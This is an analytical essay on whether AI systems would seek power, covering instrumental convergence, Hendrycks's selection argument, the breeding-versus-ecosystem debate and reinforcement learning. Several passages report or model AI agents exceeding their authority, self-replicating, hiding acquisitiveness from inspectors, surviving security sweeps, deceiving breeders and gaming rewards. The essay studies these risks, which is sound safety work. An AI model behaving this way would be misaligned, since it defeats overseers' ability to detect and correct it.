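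Much of their remaining disagreement is about what a goal can concern. Tarsney's outcomes exclude how the agent reached them, so two routes can lead to the same outcome. Gallow thinks that real decisions involve complete worlds, which include the agent's own choices. A machine calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations, and then no position offers everything that another does. If Sia chooses among three acts in such a decision, it has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one, so no act is certain. Tarsney accepts that a strong aversion to seeking power would remove the certainty, but adds that if we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion.

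Whether a trained machine has reason to care how it gets resources depends partly on its training. If developers score a pump-minder only on how much water it moves, they give it no reason to care how it gets its batteries, and Tarsney's model seems to fit better. They may give it a reason if they also score its conduct.

### When the comparison gives no answer

Tarsney's conditions are hard to meet because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He calls the application to resources "a bit more tenuous", since few resources help with every goal. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

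His proof compares a power to veto with a power to promote. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with the other nine prefers the veto, because promoting an outcome would still leave a 1/12 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to promote it, because that gives it a 25 per cent chance of success, compared with about 11 per cent under the veto. Neither position is simply more powerful, and predicting the agent's choice requires knowing whether it is easy or hard to please.

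The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a real chance of total control, and much less about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for total control and trying for it is dangerous.

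### From some power to all of it

Thorstad says an argument about catastrophe must show that machines would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, not just that they would seek some power. For example, he hopes to receive his salary every month, but this does not mean he wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

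In a simple case where total control would guarantee the agent's goal and a failed bid for control would leave it with nothing, the agent should make the bid only if it is more likely to work than ordinary means. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of success by ordinary means would need a more than 95 per cent chance of winning control. An agent whose goal is so ambitious that ordinary means give it one chance in a thousand would need only a better than one in a thousand chance. Any weight the agent gives to human welfare raises the threshold. A modest goal therefore gives considerable protection, unless the agent expects to win easily.

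Thorstad thinks that defenders of the argument have not shown that developers will build agents with goals dangerous enough to lead to disaster. A machine that slightly overvalues green tea, for example, is misaligned but harmless. He accepts that training can go wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. But he thinks no known case of a goal generalising badly is nearly severe enough to lead to disaster, and many of the cases involve very simple systems.

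He contrasts them with language models, which understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

What a model says in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could very probably have explained why hacking is wrong. The hack was nowhere near a bid to disempower humanity, so it is better evidence that AI agents can go beyond their authority than that they would try to take over. Tarsney, replying to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, does not defend the whole case for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight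 to give it. But he observes that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and will not give way, one person's power limits another's. Grace shows that this can happen even when their goals are compatible. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with a world of red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy needed to make it.

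## The view that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones

In Grace's example, the lover of red things and the lover of cubes compete for energy because each has a goal and plans how to reach it. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could fill the world with selfish AI systems even if none of them planned to be selfish. His premises are that AI systems will undergo natural selection and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

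He expects this selection to happen through ordinary business. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent only to avoid detection. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law, so it will earn at least as much unless the courts are vigilant. Other firms copy whatever earns most. As months pass without visible trouble, managers check less often and hand over more decisions. Lawless agents can spread this way even if nobody wants them to.

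### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection. Its members must vary, they must pass on some of their differences, and some variants must leave more successors than others. These conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three.

AI systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Hendrycks expects many systems to improve gradually side by side. If a single system suddenly surpassed all the others, as some people fear, his argument would not apply because there would be no population to select from.

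Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, so the systems need not reproduce. Developers can copy a system exactly, adapt an old version or train a new system to imitate it. Even when they train from scratch, they reuse the architectures and data that worked last time. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, whose makers copied successful features from one another.

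Differences in fitness are the easiest condition to meet, since people run more copies of systems that serve them well. But AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* points out that people copy what seems useful, so systems that only look good can also spread. Fitness also depends on how long a system stays in use. If a firm can switch off one system in a minute but would have to stop work for a week to remove another, the second is more likely to be running next year.

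Meeting the conditions shows only that some selection will occur. Hendrycks accepts that its strength depends on the systems' rate of change, their variety and the intensity of competition between them, all of which he expects to be high. He also stresses that selection depends on the number of generations, and generations of software can be very short.

### The Price equation and a population of copiers

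An equation that George Price published in 1970 gives the size of the effect. Let *z* be an individual's value for some trait, *w* the number of copies it leaves, and *d* the average difference between its copies and itself. A bar marks an average over the population. In each round, the average value of the trait changes by

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] / w̄.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and zero when either the trait or the number of copies does not vary. E is an average over the population. In words, a trait becomes more common to the extent that individuals with more of it tend to leave more copies, plus or minus any systematic change during copying.

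Suppose that 1 per cent of a large population of AI systems are acquisitive, and that each of these leaves 1.1 copies per round while every other system leaves one. Copying is exact, so *d* is zero. If *z* is 1 for an acquisitive system and 0 for any other, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.00099. After one round the acquisitive share has risen from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, a change too small to notice. But the ratio of acquisitive systems to others, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by a tenth every round. After 49 rounds it has grown about 107-fold, and acquisitive systems are in the majority.

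The acquisitive share grows fastest around the halfway point, where the same advantage adds 2.4 percentage points in one round. It passes 99 per cent after 97 rounds. As with the battery collectors, none of this involves planning. The acquisitive systems take about half a century to reach a majority if a round is a yearly product cycle, but only seven weeks if software replaces the worst performers every night. With an advantage of 1 per cent instead of 10, they need 462 rounds to reach a majority.

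### What "selfish" means, and why kindness might not protect people

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. In this sense, a cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish whatever its intentions, and an AI system that takes over people's jobs is selfish even if it has no idea what a person is. He also counts a system as selfish if it helps other AI systems but not humans, because helping its near-copies spreads much the same information.

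This definition makes Hendrycks's second premise almost trivially true. When room is limited, anything that spreads does so partly by displacing something else, as a better spam filter displaces a worse one. His alarming conclusion also depends on the claim that the most effective ways of spreading will harm people. He supports this claim with examples of systems that could deceive their users, make them emotionally dependent, or become too awkward to remove.

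Nature also contains a good deal of altruism, but he doubts that the mechanisms behind it would protect humans from AI systems:

- Animals and people return favours, and they help others to earn a good reputation. Once machines can do everything better than people, Hendrycks argues, they will gain as little from trading favours with us as we do from trading them with ravens.
- Kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit to the relative exceeds the cost to the helper. Two identical copies of a program have a relatedness of 1, so even a help that returns barely more than it costs could spread among them. Their relatedness to humans is close to zero.
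- Groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats. But a group that includes humans will do so only while humans contribute something, and chimpanzees that are kind within their own troop can be vicious to the next one.

Hendrycks argues that reason could make machines moral without help from selection only if three conditions hold: reasoning can discover moral truths, machines' applying those truths is good for humans, and machines obey them. If each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about 51 per cent.

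The argument about favours is weaker than it looks for the near future. People own the computers and power stations and have the legal right to decide how they are used, so an AI system still has much to gain from pleasing them. Butler thought this dependence would last, but Hendrycks has to assume that it will end. Competition for cheaper labour is some reason to expect this, though it does not establish when it will happen. Hendrycks puts more hope in safeguards that people would have to build deliberately, such as an artificial conscience, better training incentives, regulation, and a coalition of AI systems that restrains any member trying to seize power.

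### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the biological case in more detail. They call AI evolvable when its components, its ways of learning and the conditions in which people use it can all undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from the environment.

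According to an article in Stuff, the authors accept that breeding is safer, but *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that it is still not safe, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in a thousand uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing a thousand tests, yet it would cause about a thousand disasters in a million uses. The paper adds that a system could gain leverage over its breeders by deceiving them, which could allow it to reproduce outside their control.

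Evolvable AI could also evolve in a way that animals cannot, by passing on what it had acquired and improving itself by design, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explained when it announced the paper. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit the strength he built up at the forge. The article in Stuff compares such AI to bacteria that pick up genes from their neighbours. A language model might work out which abilities would help it to replicate, find the code for them and add it to itself.

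In the Price equation, this makes *d* positive. If every system improves its own ability to gather resources and passes the improvement on, the average ability rises even when all of them leave the same number of copies. But a system that looks for the code it needs is planning, so this part of the case involves planning as well as blind selection.

Experiments with evolving programs give better evidence about blind selection. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, small programs copied themselves in a shared computer memory. Some programs lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) credits Tierra with showing that parasitism can arise spontaneously. Ray designed Tierra so that programs would evolve in it, so it is a poor guide to how easily evolution would start elsewhere, but it does show that exploitation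 can arise without planning. However, the parasites were not acquisitive, since they did well by carrying less code than their hosts.

Attempts to contain AI systems can themselves select for systems that are hard to catch. Among a million rogue copies of a program, for example, one in ten thousand might be able to hide. If each security sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders, and the survivors then multiply back to a million, each sweep makes the ratio of hiders to others fifty times larger. Hiders make up about 0.5 per cent of the population after one sweep, 20 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three.

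Hendrycks sees something similar in human history, where societies have punished cheats for thousands of generations and still have them, because many cheats behave well while others are watching. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be complete. The example supports this in one respect, since a sweep that deleted every copy would leave nothing to evolve, whereas each incomplete sweep makes the next one less effective.

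In practice, though, there is no sharp line between breeding and an ecosystem. A company might write the rule that software uses to replace the company's weakest agents, then never look at the results. Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Loose copying and short lineages

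The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of reasoning long before Hendrycks used it. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he responded to a claim that limited resources and competing replicators guarantee selection pressure. He used the Price equation to argue that this pressure could be very weak.

Companies compete for limited resources, sometimes fail and occasionally found subsidiaries. But a subsidiary resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who cannot be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate over only four. DNA, by contrast, picks up about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Copying this accurate lets a gene with a 3 per cent advantage persist for the 768 generations it needs to spread, after which another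 gene can build on it. Even then, a new mutation with that advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, since most die out by bad luck.

Loose copying would limit the spread of acquisitiveness in the population of AI systems above. Suppose that each copy of an acquisitive system has a 5 per cent chance of losing the habit, and that no other system acquires it. The acquisitive share then levels off at 45 per cent. If the chance of loss is more than one in eleven, the habit cannot spread, despite its 10 per cent advantage.

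Software can avoid this problem because computers copy files exactly, but exact copying leaves no variation for selection to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce itself with heritable changes and that selection improves how well it does so. However, most of the mutations were lethal, and a lineage that copied itself perfectly stopped evolving. Yudkowsky recommended preventing self-copying nanomachines from evolving by encrypting their instructions, so that a single error scrambles them completely and no working variant can arise. A developer could similarly check each copy of a model against a signed original. But developers and users also vary AI systems on purpose, by retraining them or rewriting their instructions, and they can then copy each variant exactly.

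The number of generations depends on what is evolving. An AI company releases a few major models a year, and each new model may inherit methods and data rather than trained parameters. Ten such generations would raise the acquisitive share in the example from 1 per cent to only 2.6 per cent, even with perfect copying, so Yudkowsky's objection is strong here. It is much weaker for instructions that a firm revises every night.

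His objection also concerns complex adaptations. In business, he wrote, human intelligence supplies the complicated ideas and bankruptcy merely sorts them. One of his readers replied that sorting alone can be dangerous. If a self-copying nanomachine has a circuit that stops it from copying, a single mutation that breaks the circuit could start unlimited growth. Sorting could also spread grasping AI systems if a few already exist. Raising their share from 1 per cent to half is only a fiftyfold increase, which fewer than six successive halvings of the population could produce if they removed only other systems.

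*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can take very little copying. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

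In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37 per cent to 94. In the market that charged for text, output fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent because the model needs to write out its working. Some surviving prompts included an instruction to be a "silent calculator". Accuracy did not fall in a comparison group where the experimenters removed agents at random.

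The agents had no information about the rules of their market, no feedback and no memory, so they could not have planned any of this. The copying was loose because the rewriting model was instructed to vary each prompt. The market that charged for text replaced only about two agents per round, so its whole population turned over about two and a half times. But selection was severe. An average agent in the first round lost about 209 units per problem and would have gone bankrupt within five rounds. The experiment does not refute Yudkowsky's point about gradual, complex adaptation, but his short-lineage argument gives little reassurance where selection is this strong and the relevant variants already exist.

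### When gathering resources pays

None of this shows that selection will favour acquisitiveness in particular. Selection will do so only if resources are scarce. If there is plenty of spare computing power, selection will favour the systems that copy themselves fastest, and stockpiling will only slow them down.

For competition to favour a system that gathers resources, those resources must also lead to more copies of that system. Yudkowsky imagines a gene whose bearer saves its whole species. The gene does not become more common, because individuals without it benefit just as much. Similarly, an AI agent that wins its company more electricity gains no advantage over its rivals if the company shares the power equally among all its systems. Competition does favour a trading agent if the company runs more copies of it because of its profits.

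Finally, the copies lost through gathering must not outnumber the copies gained. Suppose that a system which gathers *r* units leaves 1 + 0.2(1 − e^(−r)) − 0.02r copies per round. The first few units bring most of the benefit, as for the planner with one job to do, but here gains and losses are both counted in copies. The best amount is about 2.3 units, which gives 1.13 copies. A system that gathers ten units leaves one copy, no more than a system that gathers nothing. Selection would therefore spread a moderate habit of gathering and eliminate a greedier one.

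Hendrycks accepts that selfishness does not always involve pursuing power. An organism may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring than by keeping them, and elephants can evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. His prediction that competition will favour power-seeking systems thus depends on which traits the competition rewards.

Pilgrim and colleagues' markets illustrate the point about costs, although their agents had nothing to stockpile. When text was free and helped the agents avoid fines, they ended up writing more, but the increase was not clearly larger than in the comparison group. When the agents had to pay for text, selection favoured those that wrote so little that they usually got the answer wrong. Most companies pay for the computing their AI agents use, and the researchers expect this to create pressure to use less.

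## The view that people breed AI systems and can breed them docile

Companies decide which of their AI systems to copy, and they can refuse to copy the acquisitive ones. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this fact. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many docile animals.

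Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that follow only if the selection is blind. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix because he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution occurs either way, but they think the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

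### More and less Darwinian processes

To compare kinds of selection, they borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009). It is like a graph in which each axis grades a population on one feature. One axis is how accurately its members copy themselves, and another is how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than on luck. A third is how smoothly fitness changes between similar variants. If it changes smoothly, one small improvement tends to lead to another, but if it changes abruptly, most small changes do harm and selection gets stuck.

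Standard Darwinian populations have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying and smoothly changing fitness. Slime moulds are a less clear case because they have no sharp divide between reproductive cells and the rest of the body. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from standard natural selection in several ways. Engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change, much as aircraft designers rely on aerodynamics as well as trial and error. They can also replace a whole design instead of adjusting it slightly. And they take ideas from competitors and older products, especially when companies publish their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing tangles the family tree so much that natural selection no longer has much influence.

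Leaps and borrowing offer less reassurance than foresight. Bacteria borrow genes from one another and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. If a popular training method happened to make systems acquisitive, borrowing could spread the trait to many companies' products at once. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on foresight, particularly in choosing which variants to keep. Even random variation can produce desirable results if an intelligent breeder does the choosing.

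### Dogs and the control of reproduction

Biologists commonly count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because the vast majority choose their own mates. Dogs meet it more fully, because people often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding. Aggression that might help a wolf therefore leaves a dog with fewer descendants.

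Boudry and Friederich say that AI companies have the same control. People decide which systems to develop and release, even when engineers let programs mutate and compete inside a computer. GPT-5, for example, is not the offspring of a GPT-4 that competed with other models in the wild. As long as people prefer obedient systems, obedience helps a system to multiply.

The argument is about who decides what traits AI systems are bred for, and it doesn't guarantee that they will decide well. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

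In the earlier example, acquisitive systems left 1.1 copies per round, every other system left one, and the acquisitive share rose from 1 per cent to a majority in 49 rounds. If breeders discard 15 per cent of the acquisitive variants in each round and none of the others, an acquisitive system leaves 1.1 × 0.85, or 0.935, copies. The ratio of acquisitive systems to others then halves about every ten rounds, and the acquisitive share falls from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent in 49 rounds.

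More generally, if acquisitive systems have a copying advantage *a* and breeders discard a fraction *d* of them, each round multiplies that ratio by

(1 + a)(1 − d).

The ratio falls if *d* is greater than a/(1 + a), which is one in eleven for a 10 per cent advantage. Breeders can therefore succeed without catching most acquisitive systems, but they have to tell them apart from harmless ones. If the same breeders also threw out 6.5 per cent of the harmless systems by mistake, the acquisitive share would stay at 1 per cent.

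### What people would choose

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a formal model in which people choose among AI systems. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from a purely verbal argument. He wanted any model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to let people use principal-agent contracts, which employers use to motivate workers they can't fully observe, for instance by tying pay to results. If the systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

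The calculation above captures only the first idea, and only crudely, because it assumes a value for *d*, which is what Cowen was asking about. He would not hire a ruthless research assistant, but he allowed that the answer depends on context and wondered whether finance bots might be the dangerous ones. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, has since modelled evolution among systems that design their own descendants, with strongly directed design in place of biology's random mutations. Determining how ruthless a system people will choose to buy still requires evidence of what they buy.

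Boudry and Friederich look for such evidence in the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and better engineering and partly because passengers care about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy produced, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Some analysts now consider the industry's safety rules excessive.

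These cases refute the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. But an airline passenger shares the risk of a crash, whereas the owner of an acquisitive trading agent may keep the profits while other people bear the losses. Such an owner has little reason to discard the agent, so *d* could be lowest where *a* is highest. Regulation or liability would have to provide that reason, as it partly did for aviation and nuclear power.

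Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between nuclear power and AI. First, nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but general-purpose AI could go wrong in many more ways. Boudry and Friederich reply that its many uses will also subject it to many kinds of testing, and they see no reason why any of this should favour selfishness. Second, engineers understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes, but admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous.

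### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues challenged the comparison with domestication in an April 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Boudry answered them at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In July, PNAS published a condensed version of his answer as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, with a short reply from Müller and colleagues.

Their main objection was that breeders of AI select for intelligence. Cattle breeders choose animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect how well people can control the herd. In AI systems, by contrast, greater cognitive capacity may erode control, according to a diagram from the paper that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reproduced in its announcement. Boudry answered that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that these computers are no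 harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers are a weak test here too, because they cannot represent or affect their operators. Boudry's answer addresses what a system wants, but the objection is also about what it can do. A more capable system might do more damage if it went wrong, and be better at avoiding correction, even if breeding had not made it more likely to go wrong.

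Selecting for one trait can also change another. Pilgrim and colleagues found that charging agents for text in a simulated market also destroyed their accuracy. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the amount of text was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong in the comparison group without a market. The researchers concluded that the link came from the underlying language model, not from selection.

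If ability and controllability had a heritable correlation of −0.3, breeding that raised average ability by two standard deviations would lower average controllability by about 0.6 standard deviations, unless breeders also selected for controllability. If the correlation were positive, breeding for ability would make systems easier to control. The market experiment didn't measure this correlation, and neither side in PNAS estimated it. In their reply, Müller and colleagues again referred to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, and Boudry has not answered that point directly.

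Another objection was that many different groups select AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developers have published its parameters. Even if its developers breed it for docility, a social media platform may then select versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may select versions that are good at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues said that this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry.

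Boudry replied that this is how domestication usually worked. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan, many without noticing. He argued that breeders who want different things are less likely to produce one selfish type, and that a system bred for harm reflects human intentions, much as an addictive cigarette does.

This shows that having many breeders does not make selection blind, but their systems may still not be docile, because breeders with different aims may all benefit from a system that gathers resources. The outcome also depends heavily on whether breeders share their stock. Suppose nine-tenths of breeders discard 15 per cent of acquisitive variants and the rest discard none. If all of them draw on a common pool, the average discard rate is 13.5 per cent and the acquisitive share still falls. If each group breeds only from its own stock, acquisitive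 systems become a majority in the group that discards none after 49 rounds. The published reply contains nothing further on this objection.

*What Does AI Want?* did return to the third point, that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry accepted that this is probably true and carries some risk, but said that dog breeders had worked the same way for millennia. The precedent helps only if failures are small enough to learn from. A farmer who grows a poisonous potato can stop planting it, but if a failure let a system copy itself beyond its breeders' reach, they might not get a second attempt.

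The two sides also disagree about how close AI development has come to blind evolution. Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are getting closer to it. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry objects that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry's response to the reply does not address these experiments.

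Much of the later exchange was about precaution. Müller and colleagues argued that when some experts fear the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry countered that such caution has caused deaths, for example by delaying vaccines and discouraging nuclear power, although he allowed that truly irreversible catastrophes might justify special treatment. Settling this disagreement about what to do under uncertainty would not show whether breeders can keep AI systems docile.

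### What breeders cannot see

Breeders can discard only the acquisitive systems they detect. Suppose that one in a hundred of the acquisitive systems in the example behaves well whenever anyone is checking. These concealed systems start as 0.01 per cent of the population. Breeders still discard 15 per cent of the visible acquisitive systems each round, but they never catch the concealed ones, which keep their full 10 per cent advantage.

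| Round | Visible acquisitive systems | Concealed acquisitive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 49 | 0.04% | 1.07% |
| 97 | less than 0.01% | 51% |

After 49 rounds, the breeders would record a fall of about 96 per cent in visible acquisitiveness, but slightly more systems would be acquisitive than at the start, and nearly all of them would conceal it. The breeders would be selecting for concealment without intending to, which is an example of what Darwin called "unconscious selection".

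Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this problem in which an intelligent system works out what its breeders want and hides its selfish motives. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument may be circular. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without leading the designers to select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

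Their first reply succeeds against anyone who uses deception to explain where selfishness came from. But concealment doesn't require a motive or a plan. At the pumping station, a machine that picked up batteries only at night would escape the notice of an inspector who came only by day, even if it didn't know that inspectors existed. The second reply depends on designers noticing the problem, which they couldn't do in this example.

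Boudry also points out that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment and points to newer models' higher scores on alignment tests. Successful breeding would raise scores, but the breeders in the table would also see scores rise if their tests measured only visible acquisitiveness. Telling the two cases apart requires tests that the systems could not have adapted to.

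The table assumes that concealment is perfect and has no drawbacks. But a system that behaves well under inspection loses opportunities to gather resources. If that halved its advantage to 5 per cent, such systems would decline if breeders caught 5 per cent of them in each round. Surprise inspections, or methods that examine a model's internal workings, might catch that many. Breeding can therefore reduce concealed acquisitiveness too, but only if breeders look for it where their ordinary tests do not.

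### If the breeders lose control

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release some, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions as an exception that our ancestors drove several large animal species to extinction, but he attributes this to a contest between one uniquely intelligent species and several large, dumb ones, whereas feral AI systems would have to compete with benign ones.

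If humans lost control of AI systems, selection would not necessarily become blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent systems would plan their own evolution. They would then be the breeders, and whether their successors were acquisitive would depend on those systems' goals.

If selection did become blind, earlier breeding might still offer some protection. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. In the simple example without concealment, 49 rounds of breeding reduced the acquisitive share from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. If the breeders then lost control and the 10 per cent advantage returned, acquisitive systems would need 83 rounds to reach a majority instead of 49, a delay of only 34 rounds.

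## The view that reinforcement learning can install a habit of acquiring

Reinforcement learning changes a single system while its developers are still making it, whereas breeders choose among whole systems. If reward usually follows gathering during training, the system may come to gather by habit, even though it has never had a rival or a descendant. It would then have an installed drive, like the battery collectors at the pumping station.

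In 1981 the psychologist B. F. Skinner described conditioning, in which an animal repeats behaviour that has brought it food or another reward, as a form of "selection by consequences". He applied the same term to natural selection and the evolution of cultures. He thought this kind of causation occurred only in living things and the machines they make. He also saw a serious limitation in natural selection, which prepares an animal only for a future that resembles the past. Conditioning partly corrects this by letting the animal change during its life, but it has the same limitation on a shorter timescale, because the behaviour an animal or machine learns in training may not be what is rewarded afterwards.

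### From a learning rule to the replicator equation

The likeness to natural selection is mathematically exact for one simple learning rule, which John Cross proposed in 1973. An agent takes action *a* with probability π(a) and receives a reward r(a) between 0 and 1. It then raises π(a) by a fraction αr(a) of its distance from 1, and cuts the probability of every other action by the same fraction. The learning rate α is a small number that scales each step.

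On average, two things happen to π(a). With probability π(a) the agent takes *a*, which raises π(a) by αr(a)(1 − π(a)). With probability π(b) it takes some other action *b*, which lowers π(a) by αr(b)π(a). Adding these up over all the actions gives

expected change in π(a) = α × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where r̄ is the agent's average reward. Apart from the factor α, this is the replicator equation, which biologists use for the share of a variant in a population, with fitness in place of reward. For example, suppose an agent gathers with probability 0.2, and that gathering earns 1 while not gathering earns 0.5. Its average reward is 0.6. If α is 0.1, the probability of gathering rises by an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.008, per trial.

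Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator equation as time becomes continuous. In an earlier version of the paper, they compared the learning model with a model of biological evolution. The biological model converged to the same equation, but they found that the learning model did so only under certain conditions.

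Modern systems usually learn by a policy gradient. A neural network gives each possible action a score, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction depends on how step size is measured. The natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives a replicator-type update from this gradient. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out that the ordinary policy gradient, which uses the change in scores instead, produces a different, cubic equation. The paper treats the replicator equation as a simplification that is easier to analyse.

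The difference matters most for rare behaviour. If there are only two actions, one with probability *p* and a reward higher by *d*, then *p* grows at these rates:

- p(1 − p)d under the replicator equation
- 2p²(1 − p)²d under the ordinary policy gradient

The ordinary rule is half as fast as the replicator equation when *p* is one half and about fifty times slower when *p* is 1 per cent, so ordinary training depends more heavily on what the system already tends to do. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a system that mixes several fixed policies. If two of them earn the same maximal reward, the one that starts out more common steadily increases its lead. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them would stay the same.

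### What the likeness leaves out

Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding than to blind selection, because designers set the reward. If they deduct points for needless gathering, then by the same equation it will become rarer. But designers do not choose every habit that helps to earn the reward. Developers who score a pump-minding machine on how much water it moves may end up with one that collects batteries, although none of them thought about batteries.

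Copies do not compete for survival in reinforcement learning, and an action that becomes rare during training can become common again if the rewards change. Drexler stresses that training does not directly reward a system for lasting. But it can still strengthen any behavior that helps earn the reward, and on a long task this may include staying switched on and holding resources.

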